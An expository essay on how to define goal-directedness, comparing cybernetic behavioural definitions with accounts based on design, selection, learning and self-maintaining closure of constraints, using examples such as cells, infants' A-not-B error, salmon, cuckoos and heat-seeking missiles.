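A living cell constantly replaces its own parts. An enzyme speeds up a reaction without the reaction using it up, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together. Such parts are *constraints*, meaning they channel a process while staying much the same. But constraints wear out, so the cell has to build new enzymes, using reactions that depend on other enzymes, which it also has to build. Reactions inside the membrane make the molecules that repair it, and the cell's DNA helps build the machinery that reads DNA.

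A system has *closure of constraints* if its own processes rebuild the constraints they depend on. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) equate this with "closure to efficient causation", meaning that the system itself makes whatever brings about its changes, as a cell makes its enzymes. A cell that is closed in this sense still takes in food and gives off waste.

Nothing in a heating system rebuilds the thermostat, and a virus on its own can't make the parts it needs to multiply. A candle flame is closer to a cell, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does not make or repair the wick.

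Closure provides a standard because the cell exists only as long as it keeps succeeding at tasks such as repairing its membrane. Barandiaran and Rama explain the functions of organs similarly. The heart's function is to pump blood at a suitable rate because the rest of the body depends on this to maintain itself and the heart. On this account, the cuckoo that flies north is failing because it will starve, whatever its ancestors did. The account also implies that the duplicate from the marsh has goals from its first moment, which is an advantage over the accounts based on selection and learning.

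But staying alive is a very general goal, and someone looking for ginger ale at a party is not usually trying to survive. Barandiaran and Rama therefore extend the idea of self-maintenance to habits, which strengthen themselves through use. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject with goals, but that many interdependent habits can form an organisation that maintains itself. Particular goals then matter as means to wider ones. Someone who finds no ginger ale in the fridge may try a shop or drink something else.

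Barandiaran and Rama include responses of this kind in their definition of purposeful behaviour. After a failure, the system must adjust its method, try another, or abandon the goal for one that fits its wider aims. Repeating the same action can also qualify if the goal calls for it, as when someone keeps knocking on a door, but not when a faulty washing machine runs the same programme for ever.

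They illustrate this with a well-known mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches in A again. Infants make the mistake more often after more trials with A, and less often if they stand for the B trials instead of sitting.

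Barandiaran and Rama attribute the mistake to a conflict between the infant's memory of moving towards A and its short-term memory of seeing the toy go into B. Infants look at other people more after a wrong search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. An observer who recorded only where they searched would miss this and might conclude that their goal was to reach A. What infants do after searching at A would be more useful evidence, but Barandiaran and Rama found few published observations of it, although psychologists told them that infants sometimes go straight from A to B.

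Self-maintenance does not explain every goal so easily. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. Reaching the spawning ground is surely its goal, since it leaps up waterfalls to get there, but the journey destroys the organisation that supposedly gives it goals. Habits do not help explain this, because they die with the salmon. If the salmon is maintaining its lineage instead, the standard no longer comes from the organisation of the individual fish, and natural selection seems to explain the journey better.

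### What critics thought cybernetics had missed

According to Nahas, the idea that goals must belong to a self-maintaining individual comes from three critics of cybernetics: Jonas and the French philosophers Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon. They argued that a system's behaviour does not show which individual has a purpose, or why anything counts as a failure for that individual.

Jonas illustrated the first point with a pilot steering a ship. We would say that the pilot has the purpose and the ship is only a means. Jonas thought that cyberneticists had to attribute the purpose to the whole arrangement of sensors, controls and ship, just as they would if an automatic device replaced the pilot. An organism is different because it maintains itself as a distinct individual through *metabolism*, the chemical activity that keeps it alive. Jonas held that its own existence is therefore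 its basic goal.

Simondon compared organisms with crystals. A crystal grows in a solution that contains more dissolved material than it can stably hold, and stops growing when the excess is gone. An organism also develops by drawing on its surroundings, but it preserves its capacity for further change. Simondon concluded that stability is a means for an organism, not its end. This is a fair criticism of any theory that describes life only as holding certain variables steady, because a caterpillar that kept everything steady would never become a butterfly.

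The argument about failure was about patients with swinging hands, whom Rosenblueth and colleagues had compared to a machine that overcorrects. Jonas objected that the swinging is a failure only because the patient is trying to drink. Canguilhem thought such a patient's behaviour was already an attempt to adapt. The patient might, for instance, learn to use both hands or a straw. For Canguilhem, health is the ability to adopt new norms when circumstances change, and illness reduces that ability. He thought machines were too rigid to be healthy or ill in this sense.

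A cybernetician can reply that a standard is any value that a mechanism acts to maintain. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, mention a similar argument, that a heat-seeking missile's purposiveness is intrinsic and does not depend on its designer's conscious intentions. The machine that swings past a light fails by its own standard, because its circuits measure the error and act to reduce it. This seems a good answer to Jonas's point about the patient, because the failure does not depend on what an observer wants.

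The answer works less well when the target itself is the problem. During a fever, a body that regulates its temperature to 39 degrees shivers at 37. The target of 39 is correct by the mechanism's standard, but whether it is good for the patient depends on something else, such as whether it helps clear an infection. An engineer could add a second mechanism that changes the first one's target, which would meet part of Canguilhem's objection about rigidity, but the second mechanism's target could also be wrong. Survival can be the final standard for judging an organism's targets, whereas a thermostat's targets are ultimately judged by what its owner wants.

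However, closure alone does not establish that a system has its own goals. In 1972 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms as networks that continually produce themselves, which is very close to closure. Yet they thought purpose was only part of an observer's description and explained nothing about how organisms work. Nahas concludes that describing this kind of organisation does not automatically justify explanations by goals. Varela later changed his mind and adopted Jonas's argument that we know purpose from our own experience and recognise it in other living things. Nahas finds this difficult to reconcile with scientific naturalism, the view that science can account for everything in nature.

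### Which question the definition answers

The four sources disagree about quite simple cases. The table shows which of them would provide a standard for each system to meet.

| | Design | Selection | Learning | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile with fixed wiring | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot that learned to open the door | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Young cuckoo flying to Africa | No | Yes | No | Yes |
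| Duplicate cuckoo on its first flight | No | No | No | Yes |

All four systems could meet the behavioural definition. If the definition also required one of these sources, some of them would no longer count as having goals, although we could predict their behaviour just as well as before. It therefore seems better to use the behavioural definition to identify what a system is aiming at, and the sources to help determine whether it should be aiming at that, and for whose sake. We can then say that the cuckoo with the reversed sense of direction is aiming north and that this is a mistake.

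The drawback is that the definition can't identify malfunctions by itself, or distinguish the missile's goal from the cuckoo's. The missile's goal is its own in the sense that it stays with the missile when the surroundings change. The cuckoo's goal is its own in a further sense, because the cuckoo must reach Africa to survive. Self-maintenance explains this difference best, although it doesn't easily account for the salmon.

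López-Díaz and Gershenson also separate these questions, but draw the lines differently. They use "autonomy" for a system's ability to rebuild the constraints it depends on, and "goal-directedness" for a tendency to keep itself viable. They reserve "agency" for systems that also act in anticipation of possible futures. None of this requires a particular material, so a synthetic system could qualify. They propose testing for closure by disrupting a constraint and checking whether the system restores or replaces it without outside help. A cuckoo can regrow a lost flight feather, whereas a missile can't repair a broken fin even if it can still steer towards the aircraft.
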